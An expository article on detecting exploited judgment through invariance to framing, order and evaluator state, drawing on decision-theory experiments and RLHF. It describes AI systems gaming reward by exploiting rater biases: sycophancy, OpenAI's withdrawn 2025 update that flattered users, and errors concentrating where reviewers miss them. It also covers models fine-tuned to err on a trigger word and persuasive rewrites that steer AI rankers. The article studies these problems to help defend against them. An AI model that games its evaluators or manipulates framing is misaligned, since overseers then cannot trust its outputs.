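# Sensitivity to framing, order and evaluator state as a sign of exploited judgment

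## Exploited judgment and the invariance criterion

An exploited judgment is a verdict that a person reaches because of a weakness in how they judge rather than the merits of what they are judging. The invariance criterion is a proposed way to detect such verdicts when nobody knows the right answer. A good argument should persuade a tired reader as much as a fresh one, and be as persuasive in plain words as in polished ones, while a trick should work in some of these conditions and fail in others. Economists place a related requirement on rational choice, called description invariance, under which a person's preferences should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions they read. Detecting exploited judgments has become pressing in AI safety because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on human verdicts, and a model that learns to win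 approval may learn to win it by tricks.

### How human verdicts train and test AI models

The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions. They then show human evaluators, or raters, two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

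The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons. Each answer gets a number r, and the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two answers have equal numbers, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A's number is higher by 1, A has about a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until they fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true, and Lambert warns that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the one it was compared with.

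Verdicts come in other forms too. Some developers use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or an eight-point scale that rules out ties, though they commonly reduce the result to a choice of A or B before training. Others collect scores from 1 to 5 for single answers, or a thumbs-up from ordinary users. People also use these kinds of verdict to test finished models. For example, Arena, a public website, shows visitors two answers and collects their votes.

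RLHF is now only one part of training. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers reward correctness directly. Human judgment matters most for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these fuzzy tasks and gives the example of deciding what a research paper implies.

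Training of this kind reinforces whatever raises the score, regardless of why. Lambert lists several habits of raters that a model can pick up: they are swayed too much by the opening of an answer, favour length and certain kinds of formatting, and like answers that agree with them (sycophancy). Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explain that mistakes reviewers notice lower the model's reward and become rarer, while those they miss go unpenalised, so the errors left after training gather where reviewers are least likely to catch them. None of this requires an intention to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

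In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company believes that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. Testing did not stop the release. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, while a few expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then withdrew it within days. The user trial, like the training signal, relied largely on whether people liked the answers, so it had much the same blind spot. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described the general worry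 to an audience in Toronto in November 2026, saying that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended.

How far a system can exploit a careful human reader's judgment is uncertain. Image classifiers have adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny alterations that produce absurd labels. There may be an equivalent for people, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Slow, explicit reasoning can catch errors that a quick impression misses. But both can err in the same direction, and reasoning that protects people from human persuaders may not protect them from a system trained against millions of verdicts.

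### Why error cannot define an exploit

Irving and Askell explain why calling a verdict exploited whenever it is wrong does not help where help is most needed. If developers had an independent source of truth, they would train on it directly. They use human judges because they have none, so they cannot measure whether the judges reached the correct answer.

The same problem arises in more formal work. A 2025 post from UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, and assumes that the judge errs on at most a small fraction ε of questions. A commenter asks how any experiment could establish ε when so many of the questions have no known answer to compare with. One reply is to have larger teams with more expertise and more time judge some of the questions. That gives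 a better reference point, but it is still a human verdict.

Even where the truth is available, whether a judgment was exploited depends on how the rater reached it, not on whether it is correct. A rater who picks the correct answer because it is longer has been lucky, and the same habit will produce an error when the longer answer is wrong. Conversely, someone can weigh honest evidence well and still reach a false conclusion because the evidence happens to be misleading.

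Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly assigning White-sounding or African American-sounding names. With otherwise identical résumés, the name significantly changed the chance of a response. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name, so the result shows that something other than merit influenced the employers' decisions. This suggests a way to detect flawed judgment that requires knowing only that a feature is irrelevant, which is much less than knowing the right verdict.

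### The criterion, stated exactly

Write a verdict as v(c, p, s). Here c is the content, meaning the claims and the reasons offered for them; p is the presentation, which covers wording, order and layout; and s is the state of the evaluator, such as their mood, their tiredness or the time they have. People do not always give the same answer twice, so v is best read as an average over repeated occasions. Now let c + a stand for the same content with an argument a added to it. The force of the argument is the verdict with it minus the verdict without it:

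F(a; c, p, s) = v(c + a, p, s) − v(c, p, s).

The criterion requires this force to stay constant when p and s vary and c does not. For any presentations p and p′ that carry the same content, and any states s and s′,

F(a; c, p, s) = F(a; c, p′, s′).

It places no limit on how an argument's force may change with c. For example, an argument can rightly add little for an evaluator who has already read the same point elsewhere in the text.

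Suppose an evaluator scores, from 0 to 100, how strongly a report supports replacing an old bridge. Argument a is an inspector's finding that two of the main cables have corroded. On a good morning, the evaluator gives the report 40 without the finding and 60 with it. After a sleepless night, when everything looks less worth doing, the scores are 30 and 50. The full report's score has dropped by ten points, but the force of the finding is 20 on both days. Tiredness lowered the starting point, but someone who compared only the final scores would conclude that it had weakened the argument.

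The result is different for a closing paragraph that confidently repeats the recommendation under a bold heading but gives no new reason. Such a paragraph might raise the morning score from 40 to 55, but only from 40 to 41 when set in plain type and flat prose. Its force has fallen from 15 to 1, so the criterion marks it as suspect. The baseline is unnecessary here because rewording the paragraph leaves the rest of the report unchanged, so any change in the verdict is a change in the paragraph's force. The baseline is needed when the change also affects how the evaluator sees everything else, as a change of mood does.

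Subtraction also needs a suitable scale. Suppose a piece of evidence moves an evaluator's reported probability from 40% to 60%. By Bayes' rule, it has multiplied the odds by 2.25, from 2 to 3 up to 3 to 2. The same evidence would move an evaluator who began at 80% only to 90%, which is half as many percentage points, although both responded to it in the same way. Raw scores near the top or bottom of a range can likewise make an argument with a steady effect look fragile. On a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the step is about 0.81 for both evaluators. The gap r_A − r_B in the Bradley-Terry formula is the log-odds of choosing A, so enough pairwise choices can supply such a scale.

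### The argument and its open premises

The case for using the criterion to detect exploits runs as follows.

1. A sound argument gets its force from its content.
2. Wording, order and mood are not content.
3. So the force of a sound argument survives changes in wording, order and mood.
4. The force of an exploit does not survive such changes.
5. So such changes separate sound arguments from exploits.

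Step 3 follows from the first two premises, provided that "from its content" means "from its content alone". It only allows us to infer that an argument was not sound if its force collapses. Inferring that an argument is sound because its force held up also requires premise 4, which nothing in the first three steps supports.

Premise 1 is easy to grant as a claim about the force an argument deserves, but the formula measures the force it has on a particular person, which depends on whether that person could follow it. A correct proof in clumsy notation may persuade nobody. A critic of premise 2 can say that a speaker's choice of words often informs the listener, that the order of reasons may show how they depend on one another, and that the reasons sometimes justify alarm. A critic of premise 4 can say that some of a judge's weaknesses are triggered by content rather than wording. Irving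 and Askell imagine a judge with an ethical bias who gladly accepts any statement that reinforces it, and rewording the statement would not obviously make such a judge less receptive.

### Where the idea comes from

No single work introduced the criterion in this form. Irving and Askell supplied much of the background by arguing that different ways of asking people about their values interact differently with human biases, and so yield better or worse answers. They contrasted asking "Do you prefer A or B?" directly with asking for the preference in light of an argument S. In the notation above, the difference between the two answers is the force of S. Their main concern was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, who picks a winner. They did not claim to know whether debaters trained this way learn to help the judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses.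 They wondered whether people judge better when debaters keep to calm, factual statements than when debaters try to trigger strong emotions, but allowed that the reverse might be true.

They also wanted ways to identify good judges without an independent source of truth, for example by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people who had more time to think. They added that finding out whether such a filter works requires first trying it on questions with known answers, a condition that applies equally to the invariance criterion. All this, they argued, required experiments with people. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that draws on their paper, now calls for studies of how small perturbations affect such methods.

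Researchers also applied invariance to the AI model itself. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding out what a model internally represents as true, even when its training rewards it for writing something else. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI worked on a probe for this, a simple formula that computes a truth score for each statement from the model's internal activations. A logically consistent person should give roughly the same credence to every paraphrase of a statement, so the group added a term that penalises the probe when its scores vary between paraphrases. They tested it on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" did, fitting probes on easy Alice questions and trying them on hard Bob ones.

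The gains were small. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best combinations of terms averaged 0.648, against 0.63 for a simple baseline with no paraphrase term. EleutherAI concluded only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", but thought the idea worth trying again on more capable models. A later post, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, warns that methods for drawing knowledge out of models without labelled answers may fail where people hold a consistent and salient belief that is wrong, and a popular misconception stays the same however it is paraphrased.

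Before these results appeared, an early report that the paraphrase term made elicitation work much better had prompted a broader claim about human thinking as well as AI. A frame is the set of questions one asks about a thing and the aspects one treats as important. What is true of the thing does not generally depend on the frame, though statements that refer to themselves may be an exception. Similarly, the choice of coordinates in physics can make a calculation easy or hard but cannot change what happens. A process well suited to finding the truth will therefore tend to be frame-invariant. If a new frame changes what someone thinks or feels about a question, this is a sign that the process serves some other purpose or serves truth badly.

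That claim is weaker than the numbered argument, since it describes only a tendency and leaves open that a frame-sensitive process may be honest but poor. It comes with a definition of frame control. A person's way of seeking the truth may be frame-invariant only within a certain domain. Someone else controls their frame by pushing on them a frame that takes them outside that domain, and doing so deliberately is manipulation. In terms of v(c, p, s), an evaluator responds steadily to reasons across some range of presentations, and the manipulator picks a p outside it. A system trained on that evaluator's verdicts could end up outside the range without planning to, because the scores were higher there.

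## Description invariance and procedure invariance in the theory of choice

Economists and psychologists divide invariance into two requirements. Description invariance requires that preferences stay the same when the options are reworded, and procedure invariance that they stay the same when the method of asking changes. A rater who meets the first requirement may still fail the second, for example by choosing one response over another but giving the other a higher score.

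Write x ≽ y when a person likes x at least as much as y. Let d and e be descriptions of two options, and let d′ and e′ be other descriptions of the same two options. Description invariance requires that

d ≽ e if and only if d′ ≽ e′.

Now hold the descriptions fixed and vary the question. The person might choose between x and y, or state a price for each. Write ≽ₘ for the ordering that method m reveals. For any two methods m and n that ought to reveal the same ordering, procedure invariance requires that

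x ≽ₘ y if and only if x ≽ₙ y.

If m is choosing and n is pricing, the person should put the higher price on whichever option they would choose.

In the notation v(c, p, s), a new description is a change in p. The notation has no variable for the method of asking, because v is defined for only one form of verdict. Description invariance and procedure invariance also concern how options are ranked, whereas the invariance criterion concerns how much a reason adds. An argument could lose half its force without changing which option ranks first, and a test of preferences alone would miss the loss.

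### The disease problem

The best-known violation of description invariance comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. They described the programmes in terms of lives saved to one group of 152 students and in terms of lives lost to another group of 155.

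| Description | Certain option | Risky option | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

All four options have the same expected result, 200 survivors and 400 deaths. The two risky options are equivalent, and so are the two certain ones, unless a reader takes "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Yet the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points between the two versions. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

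Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. A person first frames the problem, which includes settling on a reference point, and then evaluates each outcome as a gain or loss from that point. A prospect that yields x with probability p and y with probability q, and otherwise leaves things as they are, is worth

w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y),

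where v is the subjective value of an outcome and w is the weight the person gives to a probability. The value function v is S-shaped. It flattens as gains or losses grow, so the first 200 lives matter more than the last 200, and it is steeper for losses than for gains.

Suppose, for illustration, that v(x) is √x for a gain and −k√x for a loss, with k above 1, and that w leaves probabilities unchanged. In the first version the reference point is 600 deaths. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2. In the second version the reference point is no deaths. The certain loss of 400 is worth −20k and the gamble about −16.3k. The certain option is therefore preferred in the first version and the gamble in the second. The reversal comes from the curve's flattening. The extra pain of losses doesn't contribute, because k multiplies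 both values in the second version. People also tend to underweight moderate and high probabilities compared with certainty, which favors the same choices.

Expertise offers little protection against framing effects. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people compared surgery with radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and the period after it, and others read that 10 of 100 die. With radiation, nobody dies during treatment, but fewer patients are alive after five years. The share preferring radiation was 18% when the figures were given as survivors and 44% when they were given as deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

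Seeing both versions does not remove the framing effect either. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that people are typically puzzled when confronted with their conflicting answers to the disease problem. After rereading it, they still want the certain option when the text counts lives saved and the gamble when it counts lives lost, though they also want to be consistent. In this respect, a framing effect is more like an optical illusion than an arithmetic mistake.

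Kahneman and Tversky found only two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to translate every version of a problem into a single standard form before judging it, but that form is hard to choose. A health official, for example, could count all deaths, deaths from disease, or only deaths from the disease in question. The other way is to judge options by expected numbers alone, which is tolerable for lives, poor for money and impossible for anything without an objective measure. They recommended the more modest practice of framing a decision in several ways to see whether the preference holds.

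### Choosing and pricing

The classic violation of procedure invariance occurs without any change in wording. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price they would accept to sell each bet.

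Participants chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time. Careless answers alone could not explain this difference. Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted a model in which people sometimes misreport their preferences by accident, and found that it would have required the two kinds of mismatch between choice and price to be about equally common.

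In a third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 students play the bets for money. The students were carefully instructed and went through the choices and prices three times. Six always reversed in the predicted direction and five sometimes did. Economists were suspicious, and Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic also replicated them among casino patrons in Las Vegas in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

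People seem to use the same information differently in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it down too little for the odds. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, which used 49 pairs, supports this. The difference between the possible losses correlated at 0.82 with how many people chose the safer bet but had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the possible winnings correlated at 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher, but not with choices.

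Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, turned this idea into a general model. Suppose that options have two attributes, x₁ and x₂, on suitable scales, and that a person values an option at

αx₁ + βx₂.

In a standard theory, the attribute weights α and β depend only on the person. In the contingent-weighting model they also depend on the task, and the ratio α/β for the more important attribute is higher in choosing than in matching, where people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally good. In one problem, respondents compared a road-safety programme that would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million with one that would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds chose the programme that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same table with one number missing. If someone filled in $40 million as the cost of the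 programme that saved more lives, that implied they would reject it at $55 million, and nearly all of the matching group gave answers of this kind. Cost therefore counted for much more in matching than in choosing.

Circular preferences could also explain the gambling results. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two explanations by adding a sum of cash that lay between a person's two stated prices and asking the person to choose between the cash and each bet. Someone who priced the long shot above the cash but then chose the cash had overpriced the long shot. Someone who chose the long shot over the cash, the cash over the safer bet and the safer bet over the long shot had circular preferences. Overpricing was the main cause, though later experiments with delayed payments also found a good deal of circularity.

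In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, a follow-up to the 1988 work, the most important attribute counted most in choices, less in ratings, and least in matching and pricing. Of these tasks, rating is the closest to scoring an AI output. If raters care most about accuracy, one would expect it to count for more when they choose between two answers than when they score each answer from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on choices could then learn a different ordering from one trained on scores, even if no rater made a careless mistake. Part of the gap might also arise because raters see both answers when choosing but often see only one when scoring.

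### Are the requirements binding?

Violating a rule is an error only if people ought to follow the rule. Tversky and Kahneman rank four principles behind the standard theory of rational choice by their appeal. Many theorists reject cancellation, the rule that people should ignore any circumstance in which their options yield the same outcome. Some question transitivity, which forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Tversky and Kahneman call the other two, dominance (choose what is better in some respect and worse in none) and invariance, "normatively essential and descriptively invalid". They conclude that no single theory can account for both how people should choose and how they do.

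The broad agreement about invariance is weaker evidence for the principle than it looks. As they point out, most theories build invariance into the representation of options instead of stating it as an axiom. A theory that treats a gamble as a set of outcomes with probabilities cannot express a preference between two descriptions of the same gamble. Theorists may have accepted the principle partly because their notation gave them no way to dispute it.

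One argument for description invariance rests on extensionality, a term Tversky and Kahneman take from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981). In logic, a context is extensional if swapping one name for another name of the same thing changes nothing. Choice should be extensional too, because people live with outcomes, not descriptions. If all prices and a shopper's income double, the shopper can afford the same baskets of goods as before and has no reason to buy a different one.

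But preferences depend on beliefs, and a person can believe something about a thing under one description but not under another. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother. He was mistaken about a fact, not irrational, because he did not know they were the same woman. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this by limiting the rule to descriptions that the person would, on reflection, accept as equivalent. But they also require it to hold "even without the benefit of such reflection", which is demanding. Two versions of a proof may be equivalent in a way that takes a week to see, so a reader who has had only a day can find just one of them convincing without having incoherent values.

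Extensionality does not justify procedure invariance, because the bets and their descriptions are the same in both tasks and only the question differs. Procedure invariance requires the further assumption that both answers report a single ordering that existed before anyone asked. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures yield different orderings. If a person constructs a preference while answering, neither the price nor the choice is the true preference that the other distorts. The two answers are still inconsistent, but we cannot tell from the inconsistency which one to correct.

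A more practical argument is that an inconsistent person can lose money without limit. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen bet B over bet A three times. Bet B offered a 35/36 chance of 400 points, and bet A an 11/36 chance of 1,600. Yet the student's final prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B. A trader who held both bets could sell him A for 550, give him B in exchange for A, since he prefers B, and then buy B back for 400. The trader would hold both bets again, the student would be 150 points poorer, and they could repeat the trades.

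The same trick works on framing effects if the trader controls the wording. Tversky and Kahneman told one group to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. In both problems, the choice is between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $500 or $300 richer. In the first, 72% took the certain amount, and in the second, 64% took the gamble. Someone who shared both majority preferences might pay a dollar to exchange the gamble for the certain amount when the trader describes the options as gains, and another dollar to change back when the trader describes them as losses.

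The first trade in this argument is doubtful, because the student named 550 as a price for selling A, and Lichtenstein and Slovic knew that people ask more when selling a bet than they would pay for it. The student could also notice the pattern and stop trading. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the losing trades, and two refused to change. Losing points is a reason to avoid such a trader, but it does not by itself prove that the underlying preferences are mistaken.

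Tversky and Kahneman give an example that needs no repeated trades. They asked people to make two decisions together, one between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, the other between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The certain gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. That combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which has the same odds but wins $250 or loses $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When the experimenters showed the combined options to other people, everyone chose the better one. No theory of value justifies the popular answer for someone who wants more money, so here at least the sensitivity to presentation is an error.

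Lichtenstein and Slovic resist calling their preference reversals irrational. They argue that shortcuts save effort and usually lead to acceptable results, provided that the world "is not designed to take advantage" of them. That assumption is reasonable for someone pricing an occasional bet but less safe for someone whose verdicts train an AI system, since training can teach the system to produce answers that the person's shortcuts favor.

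### Bermúdez's case for rational framing effects

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez denies that reason always requires invariance. He argues this in the book *Frame It Again* (2020) and in the article *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with replies from other researchers. His main example is Macbeth, who prefers doing his duty as a subject to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, even though he knows that taking the throne is murdering the king. His preferences are "quasi-cyclical" because they would form an ordinary cycle if he treated the two descriptions as separate options, but he does not.

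Bermúdez argues that in complicated decisions a frame can bring out real reasons, some of which are hard to appreciate without it. Someone who can see an act both as loyalty and as cowardice may understand it better than someone who sees it only one way. He extends the point to self-control, where seeing an extra drink as a broken resolution can help a person refuse it, and to disputes in which each side has to see the matter as the other does. He does not defend the answers to the disease problem, where he thinks the wording merely primes a response.

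One reply is that Macbeth has conflicting reasons rather than conflicting preferences. The act is brave and also murder, and both facts matter whichever way he describes it. Invariance applies to the preference he reaches after weighing them, and until then he is undecided. Bermúdez can answer that there may be no neutral standpoint from which to weigh them. That seems true of some hard cases, but it supports being undecided more than it supports preferring the act under one description and rejecting it under another.

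Another reply is that "murdering the king" and "bravely taking the throne" name different outcomes, since they mean different things to Macbeth. This saves invariance by making it easy to satisfy. If every difference in how an option strikes someone creates a new option, the majority answers to the disease problem become consistent too. The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter rule, under which outcomes count as different only if the difference justifies a preference between them. But under that rule we can no longer detect a violation just by comparing answers, because we must first decide which differences justify a preference.

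Bermúdez's argument matters for testing raters even if he is wrong about Macbeth. Suppose a rater approves of an AI's reply to a grieving customer when asked about honesty, but disapproves when asked about kindness. The reply may not have exploited the rater's judgment, because the rater may care about both values and have no settled view of how to trade them off.

### How large the effects are

The gap in the original disease problem was unusually wide. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 230 effects from 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants. The average effect was about 0.31 standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no choice corresponds roughly to 57% of people saying yes in one frame and 43% in the other. Effects varied a great deal with the design, including whether the wording changed the reference point or only made some outcomes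 more noticeable, and whether people chose between options or rated them.

The disease problem holds up better than that average suggests. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated it as part of the Many Labs project, which ran the same set of experiments on 36 samples with 6,344 participants. The effect was about 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. That is roughly equivalent to 63% of people choosing an option under one wording and 37% choosing it under the other, so a change of wording would still alter the choices of at least a quarter of people.

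Research on language models uses "framing" in several senses. *Framing Matters* (2026) introduces a test that changes how a dilemma is presented but not its facts or options, and counts inconsistent decisions. *FramingQA* (2026) varies whether a question assumes the right answer or a wrong one. A model misled by a false assumption has a weakness, but its error does not violate description invariance, because the assumption adds content to the question.

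The largest effect reported for AI rankers comes from FramingBench, a benchmark introduced in *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, which Kumail Alhamoud of MIT presented in 2026. It applies 19 influence techniques from advertising and communication research to the comparison articles that AI agents read when recommending products. The tests covered 10 kinds of consumer product and 7 models, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Every model's rankings changed when the articles were rewritten, even though the product specifications stayed the same. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

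That figure is for the best of the 19 techniques, not a typical one. Keeping the specifications the same also doesn't keep every reason the same, since an honest editor's praise is some evidence about a product. Ranking magnesium supplements is a different task from judging another model's answers. Still, persuasive text could influence an AI judge in a similar way, so replacing human raters with models does not by itself remove the problem.

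Standard defences against malicious instructions hidden in a document helped little. Cleaning up the document before the model reads it worked better, as did having the user state the criteria for the ranking. Cleaning resembles the standard form that Kahneman and Tversky thought too hard for people to apply in their heads. Software can apply it to every document, but someone still has to decide what counts as a product's merits and what is sales talk.

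## What counts as a neutral rephrasing

Testing an argument by rewording it also starts with separating the text's merits from its presentation. A neutral rephrasing keeps every reason in the original and adds none, so in v(c, p, s) the presentation p changes and the content c does not. If the rewriter accidentally drops a reason, the argument should lose force, and that loss isn't a sign of an exploit. Accidentally adding a reason may make an exploit appear to pass the test.

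### Three kinds of equivalence

Two sentences are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is, as with "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die". *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) defines a further condition, information equivalence, which holds when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of words. A message's evidential weight is how much it should change a particular evaluator's odds, given what that person knows and can work out. Two messages have equal weight if they should multiply those odds by the same factor.

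Each of these can hold without the others:

| Pair of messages | Logically equivalent | Information equivalent | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cup is half full" and "The cup is half empty", when the question is whether someone drank from it | Yes | No | No |
| A bridge's load limit in decimal and in binary, with a coin toss deciding the format | Yes | Yes | Not for a reader who cannot convert binary |
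| "Her fingerprints were on the safe" and "A witness saw her open it", if each multiplies the odds of guilt by ten | No | No | Yes |
| "The inspector came on Tuesday" and "The inspector came on Wednesday", when the day has no bearing on anything | No | Yes | Yes |

Replacing the fingerprint evidence with the witness's testimony should not change a juror's verdict, but it gives the juror a different reason, so it is not a rephrasing. Writing the load limit in binary is a faithful rephrasing, but it is useless to readers who can't read binary. Whether a rewording is neutral therefore depends on who reads it, what they are deciding and who they think chose the words.

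### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Logical equivalence is not enough to make a rephrasing neutral, though framing researchers long treated it as enough. If A and B are logically equivalent, whatever follows from one also follows from the other, so it seems that learning either should affect a decision in the same way. But as Sher and McKenzie's chapter *Framing effects and rationality* explains, a participant in an experiment learns that a speaker said "A", which is a different fact from A itself and from the speaker's having said "B". Speakers can describe a cup of water in endless logically equivalent ways, and they do not pick among them at random.

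Suppose a speaker will say either "A" or "B", and is more likely to say "A" when some condition C holds:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C).

By Bayes' rule, hearing "A" multiplies the odds of C by P("A" | C) / P("A" | not C), which is above 1, while hearing "B" multiplies them by a number below 1. So C is more probable after "A" than after "B", and if C matters to the decision, a rational hearer may decide differently depending on which they heard.

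Sher and McKenzie proposed that speakers tend to mention whichever quantity is higher than they expected, and tested this with dice. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice. When the rolls came out three black and three white, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported how many times it "came up black", compared with 36% of those whose die had five. For a hearer who has not seen the die and thinks either colouring equally likely, a report about black should therefore raise the probability that black was the rare colour from 50% to about 70%, and a report about white should lower it to about 21%.

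Listeners pick up such hints. In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one, and the experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and hand over "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Questionnaires showed that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose, so they seem to have drawn the inference without attending to it. A patient who hears about a treatment's "mortality rate" may likewise have some reason to suspect that the rate is unusually high.

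Sher and McKenzie are much less sure that leakage explains the disease problem. They gave people full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the certain option is therefore some evidence of the speaker's preference. But most participants described the gamble partly in lives saved and partly in deaths, a mix that does not appear in the original problem.

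Researchers also dispute whether the problem's sentences are logically equivalent. With 600 lives at stake, "exactly 200 will be saved" is equivalent to "exactly 400 will die", but "at least 200 will be saved" is not equivalent to "at least 400 will die". Someone who reads both numbers as minimums has good reason to choose the certain option in the first version, where more than 200 might be saved, and the gamble in the second, where more than 400 might die under the certain option, and most people make these choices. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), the psychologist David Mandel found that most people read the numbers as minimums and that the framing effect vanished when he made them exact. Chick, Reyna and Corbin disagreed in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016). They used examples and quizzes to teach participants that saving 200 meant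 losing the other 400, and still found framing effects. The ambiguity may enlarge the effect, but it is probably not the whole cause.

### When learning from the wording is a mistake

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. A later experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), supports this only in part. In it, 597 American adults read about a study that found girls and boys equal at mathematics. Some read that girls do just as well as boys, which treats boys as the standard, and others read that boys do just as well as girls. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Most later cited the comparison as an influence on their answer. Of these, 51% chose boys after the first wording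 and 29% after the second. Among those who did not cite it, 77% chose boys after the first wording and 35% after the second.

Participants also took a test in which they inferred a journalist's beliefs from sentences of the same form about two invented groups. Those who had chosen whichever group served as the standard averaged 80% on this test, and the others averaged 70%. The participants who were swayed by the wording thus tended to be better at inferring what a writer believes. But the wording was still a poor basis for judging mathematical ability, because what a writer may assume is weak evidence compared with test scores from about seven million students.

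The leakage argument also assumes that the speaker's words depend on the facts. An AI system trained to win approval might call every cup half full. P("A" | C) then equals P("A" | not C), so the wording gives no evidence, and an evaluator who still learns from it is making a mistake that raises the system's score. An experimenter can deliberately remove the dependence by choosing the wording with a coin flip and telling the evaluator so. Any framing effect that remains is harder to defend as a reasonable inference.

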